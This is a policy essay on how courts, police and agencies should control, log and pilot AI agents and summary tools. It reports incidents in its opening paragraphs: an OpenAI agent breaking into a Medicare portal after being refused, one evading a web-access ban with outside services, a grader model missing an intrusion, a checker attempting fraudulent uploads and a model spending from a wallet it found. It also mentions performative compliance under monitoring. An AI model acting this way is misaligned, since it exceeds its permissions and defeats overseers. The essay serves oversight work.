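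An OpenAI agent looking for statistics broke into a Medicare web portal, though nobody had asked it to. In Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*, Prime Minister Anthony Albanese says that the portal had blocked the agent and that it "didn't accept 'no' for an answer". OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had opened patient records, and Deputy Prime Minister Richard Marles called the impact "relatively minor".

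The published accounts don't include the agent's instructions, so they can't show that it disobeyed an explicit order to stay out. Financiarul's *OpenAI raportează patru incidente cu agenți AI*, which draws on Fortune's reporting, gives more direct evidence of disobedience in another OpenAI incident. That agent knew web access was forbidden but used outside services to get around the ban. It kept developing this method after it had found another way to answer the question, and even after the task was over.

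The Medicare agent lacked the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models, so a product sold to courts would probably behave better. Such incidents also seem to be rare, since OpenAI found this one in a review of billions of runs. But a court or police force can't rely on an instruction such as "use only this case file". It needs working controls outside the model that block access to everything else. The controls on the Medicare portal, an old system, failed.

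A refused request should also stop the task and alert a person, because a later attempt may succeed. OpenAI did not discover the breach until August and did not tell Services Australia until 10 September, when it emailed an inbox for tip-offs from the public. The agency took about 36 hours to notice the email. OpenAI's strategy chief, Jason Kwon, agreed at a parliamentary hearing that without the email the breach might never have become known (Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*).

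OpenAI now monitors its models in real time during tests, and an alarm goes off if they use the internet in an unexpected way. Kwon said this monitoring let the company report a later intrusion to the New South Wales government within 48 hours, according to Infobae's *Australia obligará a OpenAI y a otras empresas de IA* (2026). The Australian government has also agreed to make companies report such incidents, though its statement sets no deadlines or penalties. A buyer elsewhere can put both in its contract and name the person the supplier must call.

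Using a second AI model to monitor an agent is not enough. Financiarul reports that when an OpenAI agent downloaded hospital data without permission, the model that graded its work did not consistently flag the intrusion. In October, a model that OpenAI was using as an automatic checker tried to upload fraudulent reports.

### What the audit trail must hold

An audit trail has to serve people who were not present and may not trust the organisation that kept it. A defence lawyer wants to know where the evidence against her client came from, an appeal court needs to see what information the decision-maker had, and a journalist may want to know how many cases involved AI.

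| Record | What it can reveal |
|---|---|
| The request, the instructions, the model version and its settings | Whether an official asked a one-sided question |
| Every search and every document opened, including searches that found nothing | What the agent found and where it never looked |
| Every attempted action, including refused ones | Whether the agent stayed within its limits |
| The first draft and each later version | Which words came from the model and what a person changed |
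| Each approval, with the name, time and fingerprint | Who approved which text |
| Everything the agent sent or altered, with the earlier version | How to correct a mistake, and whom to tell |
| A standard label on the case record | Which cases involved AI |

In the warrant example, the log would record that the agent found the neighbour's description of a taller man, even if the detective cut it from the affidavit. Prosecutors in England and the United States must disclose material that could help the defence, but they can't disclose a search result that nobody kept. Running the search again may not reproduce the result, because the same request can produce different text and the supplier may have replaced the model.

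EFF examined Draft One's logs before California began requiring police to keep first drafts. A report's log showed that an officer had requested a draft and signed the statement about reviewing it, but not what the software had written. An Axon product manager said the company did not store drafts because it did not want to create "more disclosure headaches" for its customers. Another Axon employee argued that officers who use a word processor don't have to save every draft either. The comparison is weak because an officer who revises her own text is its only author, while a Draft One report also includes text written by a company's software.

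Even a simple label makes Draft One reports easier to find. The police department in Lafayette, Indiana, told EFF that it could not list its Draft One reports. The sheriff's office in Palm Beach County, which puts a disclosure in each report, searched for the product's name and found more than 3,000 from about four months.

A model's notes on its reasoning are worth keeping but can't be the main record. One OpenAI model wrote in its notes that it might not have permission to use a cryptocurrency wallet it had found, then justified using it and made a payment. Without the notes, investigators might have thought the model had missed the issue. But *The Law-Following AI Framework* (Hernandez Delgado, 2025) warns that a model can leave out or reword steps to hide the real basis for an action. The main record should therefore be a log produced by the software that carries out the actions, and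 the agent should have no permission to edit it.

Text logs are cheap to store. If an office runs 200 tasks a day and each produces 5 megabytes of logs, 250 working days produce 250 gigabytes, which fits on an ordinary laptop. Video takes far more space, so the log should hold a link to the video and a fingerprint of the file instead of another copy. Reading the logs costs more than storing them. A lawyer who spends 15 seconds on each of 400 steps needs 100 minutes for one task, so each log needs an index that lists the searches, refusals and approvals separately. OpenAI's review is an extreme case. The company has been spending more than $500,000 a day to go through about 50 petabytes of data, using its own models for much of the work.

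The harm to privacy is harder to reduce. A complete log duplicates the most sensitive parts of the case file, and it may name people whom the agent looked up but the police never suspected. Deleting those names early would protect these people, but a wrongly convicted man might need the record years later if one of them was the real burglar. It is probably best to seal such entries for as long as the case file exists, record everyone who opens them and give the public only totals and redacted extracts. A log of a judge's requests to an AI tool needs even stricter limits, because it could expose her private deliberations.

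### Law-following AI

Permissions limit the actions an agent can take, but an official can still order it to do something unlawful that its permissions allow. In *Law-Following AI*, O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues (2025) propose that agents in high-stakes settings such as government should be designed to refuse illegal orders and to avoid illegal means when carrying out lawful ones. The paper uses the term "AI henchmen" for agents that serve their *principal*, the person or body they work for, without this restraint. It mainly concerns future agents that can do anything a human expert can do at a computer.

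The argument for requiring agents to obey the law is strongest for governments. A clerk whose manager tells her to backdate a refusal letter may say no, because she has a conscience or fears prosecution. An agent does not fear prison, and if it replaces her, that check on the manager disappears. Suing afterwards is a weak remedy because the law often gives officials immunity. *AI Agents Must Follow the Law* (O'Keefe and Ramakrishnan, 2025) therefore argues that governments should verify that agents will obey the law, even when told not to, before giving the agents any power.

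O'Keefe and colleagues would impose legal duties directly on agents without giving them the rights of a person. Hernandez Delgado thinks this part is feasible, because British unit trusts and some Spanish entities already bear duties without being legal persons. She doubts the technology, because no current method can guarantee that a model will follow the law. A model that recognises a test may also comply only while it is being watched, which she calls "performative compliance". She would add continued monitoring and limits on what agents can do.

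She also argues that the proposal does not avoid the problem of giving machines good values. An agent that follows only the letter of the law will find loopholes, while one that follows its spirit has to judge what the law is for. This is a good objection, but she understates an advantage of law. Courts can settle disagreements about a statute's purpose, and no comparable body exists for moral values.

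It is hard to decide what the agent should do before a court has ruled. An agent told to send Robodebt demands in 2018 would have had to choose between its employer's view and that of the tribunal members who had already rejected income averaging.

*Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Winter and colleagues, 2026) records further objections. People often resent perfect enforcement even of laws they support, such as traffic rules, and an agent might enforce a minor rule that every clerk sensibly overlooks. It might also learn to associate men with violent crime and refuse a man's request that it would grant to a woman. Some participants thought ordinary company liability would control private AI agents well enough, but few disputed that liability deters AI agents in government less than it deters human employees there.

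*Mens rea*, the guilty mind that many crimes require, is another obstacle. *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (2026) points out that such concepts don't transfer easily to software, and that an action can be harmless when one person does it but harmful when agents do it at enormous speed and scale. In *Law-Following AI 1*, an early version of the proposal, O'Keefe argued that most people would rather live among agents that scrupulously follow the law than among agents that ignore it in pursuing their objectives. A commenter objected that the real question is whether developers would do better to encode what people want. That is a fair question, but developers may be able to do both.

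For a court or agency in 2026, the proposal is a useful addition to permission limits but can't replace them. An agent with no means of submitting a warrant application can't submit one, however badly it misreads the law. Current agents still make many legal mistakes. In November, the best model on Vals AI's test fully passed only about a quarter of its legal tasks.

An agent's refusal can decide a case. Declining to backdate a letter protects the person who would have received it, but an agent that declines to process a homeless family's application because it has misread the Housing Act has turned them away without any official considering their claim. An agent that believes a step is unlawful should therefore stop, give its reason and the provision it relies on, and pass the file to an official the same day. If the doubt concerns that official's order, the file should go to someone outside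 her chain of command.

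## Running a pilot

An agent with narrow permissions and a complete log can still write summaries that take longer to check than the file takes to read. An organisation can run a pilot to find out whether this happens, but the pilot is useful only if the organisation would give up the tool after a bad result.

Asking users whether they like a tool may not reveal whether it helps them. About half the Manchester officers who used Draft One said it saved them time, but the records showed no clear saving. Suppose a civil court wants a tool that turns a 100-page case file into a two-page summary for the judge. If the court lent the tool to a few keen judges for three months and then asked whether they liked it, they might well say yes even if it hadn't helped them.

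### Five stages

A more careful pilot has five stages. Before each stage begins, the court should write down the condition for moving on to the next, because people who have spent a year on a project can find a reason to accept almost any result. The thresholds here are only examples.

1. *Closed cases.* The court runs the tool on 300 finished cases. An experienced lawyer lists the material facts in each file, then compares the summary with the list. The court leaves out cases with published judgments, because the model may have learned the outcome in training. It moves on if at most six summaries contain a serious error and none invents a witness or reveals a protected address.

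2. *Shadow trial.* The tool summarises cases as they arrive, but no decision-maker sees the output. This is a harder test, because live files arrive in pieces, with late statements and crooked scans. Reviewers who don't work on the cases time how long they need to check each summary. The court moves on if the error rate has not risen, the agent has stayed within its permissions, and checking takes less time than a summary is likely to save.

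3. *Limited live use.* A few volunteer judges use the summaries in low-stakes cases, such as disputes over small debts, and still read the documents. The court moves on if they catch at least 80% of seeded errors, no faulty summary has changed a result, and every complaint has had an answer.

4. *Randomised comparison.* Volunteers and simple cases make a tool look better than it is. The court therefore lets chance determine which cases get a summary, as Dane County did with its risk score, and changes nothing else at the same time. It moves on if the tool saves at least the amount of time set in advance and rulings contain no more serious mistakes than before, within a margin also set in advance.

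5. *Decision to stop or extend.* Someone who neither chose the tool nor negotiated the contract compares the results with the written conditions. Success with debt claims justifies using the tool for more debt claims. For family cases, the court should go back to the shadow trial, and if the supplier changes the model, it should at least repeat the test on closed cases.

Six faulty summaries in 300 is a rate of 2%, but the true rate could be as high as about 4%. A court that handles evictions would probably want a stricter limit.

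### Consent, notice and redress

Officials can usually choose whether to take part in a pilot, but the people whose cases they handle often can't. The officers in the Manchester trial knew its purpose and could withdraw without penalty, and a university ethics board approved the study. The ethics statement by Adams and colleagues covers the officers but does not mention the people named in the reports, who had the most to lose from a mistake.

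If an official decides every case and the tool only assists, clear notice and an easy way to opt out often protect people better than asking all of them for consent, because an asylum seeker may be no freer to refuse than a suspect in a police station. The table shows how the court could arrange notice and opting out.

| Stage | Who consents | Who is told | How a harmed person gets redress |
|---|---|---|---|
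| Closed cases | The court, after a data protection review | The public, by a general notice | An independent lawyer reports any old mistake the test reveals, so that the person can appeal |
| Shadow trial | The court and the staff whose work it studies | The parties, who may object to the use of their file | The lawyer passes on important facts that the decision-maker missed |
| Limited live use | The judges; parties may opt out | The parties, who receive the summary before the hearing | They can correct the summary, or get a fresh decision from a judge who has not seen it |
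| Randomised comparison | An ethics board and the judges; parties may opt out | The parties, who also learn that chance determines who gets a summary | As in limited live use; the court also contacts everyone affected by a fault it finds later |
| Stop or extend | The official accountable for the tool | The public, including the pilot's participants | The right to a fresh decision continues after the pilot ends |

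The early stages of a pilot need a route to redress, which is easy to forget because these stages are not supposed to affect anyone. Suppose the tool's summary of a closed burglary case refers to a witness statement that the defence never received. The court can't ignore the statement just because it turned up in a test. Passing on such a discovery during a shadow trial slightly spoils the experiment, but that is much better than letting someone go to prison on an incomplete file.

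*Using artificial intelligence to improve justice services* (2026), from HMCTS, the agency that runs the courts in England and Wales, promises people "proportionate and accessible processes" for contesting an AI system's output.

### The Home Office's asylum tools

In 2024 the Home Office, Britain's interior ministry, tested two AI tools for use in asylum decisions. One summarises transcripts of asylum interviews, which can exceed 50 pages, and the other searches the department's notes on conditions in other countries. The Home Office's *Evaluation of AI trials in the asylum decision making process* (2025) is one of the more informative evaluations of a government pilot.

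The summary tool had two eight-week trials. In the first, 60 caseworkers used it and 15 did not, and in the second, 45 used it and 15 did not. Users reviewed transcripts 23 minutes faster, a saving of 32%, which implies that a review normally took about 72 minutes. The search tool saved 37 minutes per case in a comparison of 50 users with 30 non-users. Checks on a sample of decisions found similar quality with and without each tool.

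These results are encouraging, but the evaluation has weaknesses, most of them noted in its text. Caseworkers reported their own times. The department chose offices that were available, and the evaluation does not mention random assignment of caseworkers, so the users may already have been faster. Only 26 users answered the survey about the summaries, so the 23% who were not fully confident in them amount to about six people.

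The most serious problem is that the pilot could not show what caseworkers do when they receive a faulty summary, which is the main risk in ordinary use. Technical specialists checked every summary before a caseworker saw it and removed the 9% that were inaccurate or incomplete, which was a sensible way to protect claimants. The 23 minutes also appear to leave out the specialists' time.

None of the caseworkers interviewed thought the summaries had influenced their decisions, though self-reports are weak evidence. Some users saved little time because the summaries did not show where in the transcript each fact came from. The designers had left these references out to keep the pilot simple.

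The department gave the search tool to all asylum decision-makers from July 2025 and the summary tool to all caseworkers from April 2026, according to Open Rights Group's *The Use of ChatGPT in Asylum Decisions*. The group wants to ban AI from immigration decisions, but bases its findings on ministers' answers and official disclosures. It says checks since the rollout found a higher error rate than the pilot did, and that specialists checked 0.3% of the summaries produced between April and July.

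*The Home Office Is Using AI to Summarise Asylum Interviews* (Illingworth, 2026) reports that the department checked 203 summaries and 45 failed. That is 22%, with a 95% range of about 17% to 28% if the sample was random. The checkers may have used a stricter standard than the pilot's, so the tool has not necessarily become worse. But if the figure is roughly right, caseworkers now receive a faulty summary in about one case in five, and no specialist removes the faulty ones first.

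When an MP asked about the tools' error rates in April 2026, the minister's reply, the Home Office's *Asylum* (2026), repeated the pilot's figure of 9%. In another answer that month, the Home Office said that caseworkers could report faults to a special inbox and that the department logs every question caseworkers ask the search tool. Both measures are useful, but the inbox collects only the errors that somebody notices.

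Open Rights Group says the department does not tell claimants when it uses AI to summarise their interviews. Illingworth points out that claimants may correct the interview record but never see the summary. A legal opinion commissioned by Open Rights Group concluded that denying claimants the chance to correct inaccurate summaries may breach data protection law. EIN, an immigration law information service, reports that the opinion could help claimants challenge decisions made with the tools. However, claimants currently have no easy way to find out that they have grounds for a challenge.

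The Home Office replies that trained caseworkers make every decision and can't use the tools in isolation. It has promised updated evaluations. Bot Mutiny's *Home Office's OpenAI-Based Asylum Tools May Face UK Watchdog Probe, WIRED Reports* (2026) reports that the borders inspector has asked Open Rights Group for more information while choosing next year's inspection topics. The pilot's own evaluation had recommended fixing the tools' limitations before a full rollout and monitoring the tools continuously afterwards.

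### Los Angeles, Warren and Phoenix

Three American pilots have published much less about how they will judge success. The table compares what each has announced or reported.

| Pilot | Length | What it measures | Comparison group | Check on accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Home Office summaries | Two periods of eight weeks | Time, decision quality, users' views | Yes, apparently not random | Specialists checked every summary before use |
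| Home Office policy search | October to December 2024 | Time, decision quality, users' views | Yes, apparently not random | Users' ratings |
| Los Angeles court | One year | No measures reported | None reported | None reported |
| Warren police | 60 days | Officers' experiences | None reported | None reported |
| Phoenix police | 90 days | Time, overtime, arrests, case disposition and others | None reported | Not among the published measures |

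The Los Angeles court is testing Learned Hand, a research and drafting tool for judges. It has cautiously limited the tool to certain civil motions, and the year-long test may be long enough for some appeals to reveal mistakes. But Wu reports no measure of its success. In Florida, Patterson's court is trying AI tools on old as well as active cases, and he calls the preliminary results "very positive". The old cases are a good starting point because the court can compare the output with what its judges found. Without published figures, nobody else can judge how good the results are.

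The police in Warren, Michigan, gave themselves 60 days to decide whether to buy Draft One. About three weeks in, their commissioner told WXYZ that the results were "mixed", because skilled writers gained little and weaker ones saw "huge benefits". If he is right, an average across all officers would hide the difference. A trial could test this by grading each officer's earlier reports before the tool arrives. It should also measure accuracy, because officers who struggle to write a report may also struggle to find the mistakes in a fluent draft.

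Warren allowed the tool for any crime, while the sheriff in Kent County, also in Michigan, limits it to non-violent offences. Local prosecutors can make a police pilot pointless by refusing cases with AI-written reports, as they do in King County, Washington. Prosecutors in Macomb County, where Warren is, ask departments to talk to them before introducing such a tool, which takes little effort and could prevent a lot of wasted work.

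Phoenix has the clearest list of measures. According to ABC15 (2026), its pilot began on 1 October and runs to 31 December 2026 in one precinct's patrol bureau, a family investigations bureau and an assaults unit. For patrol officers, the department will track overtime, response times, calls answered, arrests, use of body cameras and time spent writing reports. For investigators, it will track two kinds of overtime, case disposition and writing time.

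Nothing on this list would reveal a false statement in a report. An increase in arrests could mean that officers had more time for police work, or that the drafts made weak grounds for arrest sound stronger. Case disposition (how a case ends) is more informative, since prosecutors may drop a case if its report is poor. But many cases from the autumn will still be open on 31 December.

Draft One plants an error in each Phoenix draft, but finding it does not measure accuracy either. In an exercise at Carnegie Mellon University, experienced officers corrected reports with more realistic errors and missed many of them, including a false statement that a suspect was holding a knife. The Federation of American Scientists' *How to Safely Bring AI into Law Enforcement*, which describes the exercise, notes that the officers had no training in editing AI text and that the setting was artificial.

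It also names two departments that have checked real reports. Boulder tried a monthly audit comparing AI-written reports with the video, and Oklahoma City compared AI-written reports with ones officers wrote themselves. Phoenix could still do both after the pilot ends, if it keeps the recordings and first drafts. It could also compare the precinct with a similar one over the same three months, to avoid mistaking a seasonal change in crime for an effect of the tool.

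### How many reports a trial needs

A trial that is too small can miss a real saving. The Manchester researchers started from the police department's past reports, which took 54.63 minutes on average with a standard deviation (a measure of how much the times vary) of 47.18. They wanted an 80% chance of detecting a saving of 10 minutes, and a 5% risk of a false alarm if the tool made no difference. The number of reports needed in each group is approximately

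n = 2 · (1.96 + 0.84)² · 47.18² / 10² ≈ 349

Here 1.96 comes from the 5% risk and 0.84 from the 80% chance. A slightly more exact method gives Adams and colleagues' figure of 351 per group, or 702 in all. Their trial collected 755 reports, so they describe it as well-powered.

But this formula treats every report as independent, and the reports came from only 85 officers. A slow writer's reports all tend to take a long time, so a tenth report from her adds less information than a first report from someone new. If *m* is the number of reports per officer and ρ is the correlation between reports by the same officer, the effective number of reports is

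N / (1 + (m − 1) · ρ)

The average officer wrote 755/85 ≈ 8.9 reports. Most of the trial's analyses suggest a correlation of about 0.1, which gives

755 / (1 + 7.9 × 0.1) ≈ 422

The 755 reports therefore carry about as much information as 422 independent ones. With 211 in each group instead of 349, the smallest saving the trial could reliably detect rises to

10 · √(349/211) ≈ 13 minutes

Collecting more reports from the same officers helps less than recruiting more officers.

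| Officers | Reports from each | Total reports | Worth in independent reports | Smallest detectable saving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 85 | 8.9 | 755 | 422 | 13 min |
| 85 | 17.8 | 1,510 | 564 | 11 min |
| 85 | 88.8 | 7,550 | 772 | 9.5 min |
| 170 | 8.9 | 1,510 | 844 | 9 min |

Running the trial ten times as long would have helped less than doubling the number of officers. However long the trial ran, 85 officers could never have provided more information than 85/0.1 = 850 independent reports. To detect a 10-minute saving in a trial of the original length, Manchester would have needed about 140 officers, more than its whole patrol division.

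The calculation also assumes that times vary as much as they did in the past. In the trial they varied far more, by more than 500 minutes. An unfinished report left open overnight can cause such variation. The planned analysis had a standard error of 39.6 minutes, so it could reliably detect only savings of about 111 minutes (2.8 × 39.6) or more, twice the time a typical report takes. A department should therefore measure the minutes an officer actively spends on a report, or decide in advance how to treat extreme times.

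The Federation of American Scientists argues that many departments would save money if AI saved each officer just tens of minutes a week. If an officer writes ten reports a week, saving half an hour means saving three minutes per report, and a pilot would need almost 3,900 independent reports in each group to detect that difference. About three-quarters of American police agencies have fewer than 25 officers, so hardly any could run such a pilot alone. They would need to pool their results or rely on a national research programme, which the federation proposes.

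### What an audit without errors shows

Serious errors may be so rare that auditors find none during a pilot. If they check 300 drafts chosen at random and find no serious errors, the true error rate could still be as high as about 1% (3/300, at 95% confidence). At that rate, an office that produces 20,000 drafts a year would have about 200 with serious errors. To lower the limit to 0.1%, auditors would need to check about 3,000 drafts and find no serious errors.

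The limit also holds only if auditors notice every error. If they catch only 80%, checking 300 drafts gives about as much evidence as checking 240 perfectly, and the limit rises to 1.25%. A department can build up the sample gradually by checking 25 drafts a month, which makes 300 in a year. It has to start again if the supplier changes the model, because the earlier drafts came from a different system.

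A clean audit of 300 is therefore a reasonable condition for limited live use, where a judge reads the documents anyway, but it doesn't justify removing the judge's check.

### The legal rules for tests

Articles 57 to 60 of the EU AI Act provide two ways to test a high-risk system before it goes on the market or into service. One is a *regulatory sandbox*, a controlled test that a national authority supervises under an agreed plan. Under Article 57, a provider that follows the plan and the authority's guidance in good faith will not be fined under the Act, but must still compensate anyone it harms. Article 58 leaves details such as who may take part to further European Commission rules.

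Article 59 of the EU AI Act lets developers reuse personal data in a sandbox for certain systems in the public interest, including ones that improve public administration. The processing must stay isolated and must not lead to any decision about the people concerned. These conditions suit tests on closed cases and shadow trials, but not live use. Police and prosecutors also need a specific basis in EU or national law to process the data.

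Article 60 covers real-world tests outside a sandbox. The provider must register the test and get a market surveillance authority to approve its plan. The test can normally last up to six months, and the provider may extend it by another six. The organisation running the test must be able to reverse or disregard the system's output. Participants must give informed consent and may withdraw at any time without giving a reason. In policing, the provider may test without consent if asking for it would make the test impossible. The test must then have no negative effect on the people involved, and the provider must delete their data afterwards.

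That exception fits a shadow trial because nobody acts on the output. A face-recognition test that leads to an arrest would fall outside it. Article 60 applies only before a system goes on the market or into service, so a court that tries out a commercial product already on the market has to follow the ordinary rules for deployers.

Memorandum M-25-21, issued by the White House's budget office in April 2025, sets rules for how US federal agencies use AI. If an AI system's output is a principal basis for decisions with legal or similarly serious effects, the agency must test the system before using it, assess its impact, provide human oversight and offer people a way to appeal. Agencies may exempt a pilot from these minimum practices if the pilot is limited in scale and duration and the agency's chief AI officer certifies and tracks it. Even then, they must follow the practices where practicable,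 and give people notice and a choice about taking part where possible.

The exemption makes small experiments easier, but it also gives an agency a reason to keep calling a tool a pilot. A fixed end date and a cap on the number of cases would prevent this. The memorandum does not bind courts or city police, so the Los Angeles court and the Phoenix police do not have to follow it.

In England and Wales, the 2026 position statement from the Courts and Tribunals Judiciary covers pilots as well as permanent use. Scottish Legal News reports that a steering group chaired by the lead judge for AI must assess the legal, ethical, operational, security and data protection issues before a new product or use can proceed. The statement, as quoted by Legal Cheek, makes this group the "sole route for oversight" of developing, piloting and deploying AI tools, and a place to raise concerns.

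The courts began with lower-risk uses in controlled settings. They tested how reliable the tools were, how much human checking they needed and how they handled sensitive material (Rose, 2026, *Judiciary to take "cautious but positive" approach to AI use*). These are the right questions, and publishing the answers would help other courts. A single steering group can prevent every court from repeating the same mistakes. But because it both approves the tools and oversees the pilots, someone outside it should evaluate the pilots.

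The Ministry of Justice plans a more ambitious pilot in the Crown Court, in which AI assistants would analyse case material, research the law and identify cases that are ready for trial (Scottish Legal News). Identifying which cases are ready could affect how long a defendant waits in custody, so this task should stay in a shadow pilot, where the results aren't used in real cases, until the assistants' errors are known.

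### A protocol for a court summary tool

The protocol below is for the randomised comparison, after the summary tool has passed the first three stages. The court's main concern is that judges who use summaries might overlook facts. Suppose that 5% of rulings misstate or overlook a material fact without the tool, and the court wants to rule out an increase of more than three percentage points. With a 5% risk of wrongly passing a tool that is worse by that much, and an 80% chance of passing one that makes no difference, each group needs

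(1.645 + 0.84)² · 2 · 0.05 · 0.95 / 0.03² ≈ 650 cases

Ruling out an increase of one point would take about 5,900 cases in each group. Half of each judge's cases get a summary, so the pilot compares rulings by the same judge, which avoids most of the clustering problem in Manchester.

Subgroups need a separate calculation. If a fifth of the cases involve someone without a lawyer, each group in the pilot has only 130 such cases, and the court can rule out only increases of about seven percentage points or more. The court should also choose a small number of subgroups in advance, because checking ten would create a chance of about 40% of at least one false alarm.

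The accuracy review is the largest cost. At an hour per file, one reviewer needs 1,300 hours, and a second who rechecks a fifth of the files needs another 260. Together, that is roughly a year's work for one lawyer. A small court could share the trial with other courts or, if it can't afford the trial, continue with limited live use.

| Item | What the court commits to before the first case |
|---|---|
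| Question | Do summaries save judges time without causing more serious mistakes in their rulings? |
| Cases | 1,300 contested civil claims with files of about 100 pages, and none about liberty, children or the loss of a home |
| Assignment | A computer randomly gives half of each judge's cases a summary with page links. Judges read the documents in every case |
| Consent and notice | An ethics board approves the trial. Parties learn of it before the hearing, receive any summary and can opt out without giving a reason |
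| Main outcomes | The share of rulings that misstate or overlook a material fact, and the judge's minutes per case, including checking |
| Other outcomes | Days until the ruling, corrections that parties request, and successful appeals within a year |
| Blinded accuracy review | A lawyer from outside the court reads the file, lists the material facts and only then reads the ruling, without knowing whether the judge had a summary. A second lawyer independently repeats a fifth of the reviews, and a third settles disagreements. Reviewers also guess which rulings used a summary. If they guess right much more than half the time, the blinding has failed |
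| Check on the tool | Other reviewers compare 300 uncorrected summaries, chosen at random, with the files |
| Subgroups | Parties without lawyers, parties who need an interpreter, and the longest tenth of files |
| Pause the same day | The tool reveals confidential material, attempts an action outside its permissions, or produces an error that changes a result |
| Stop for good | Halfway through, rulings made with summaries contain at least 17 more serious mistakes than the others. If the tool made no difference, this would happen less than once in 500 trials |
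| Redress | A party can have the summary corrected or, if a faulty summary may have affected the ruling, get a fresh decision from another judge at no cost |
| Decision | A senior judge who did not choose the tool extends its use only if it saves at least 15 minutes per case and the results rule out an increase of three points in serious mistakes |
| Publication | The court publishes this plan before the first case and the full results within six months of the last ruling, including every type of error and the model version. The supplier has no veto. The court adds the appeal results a year later |
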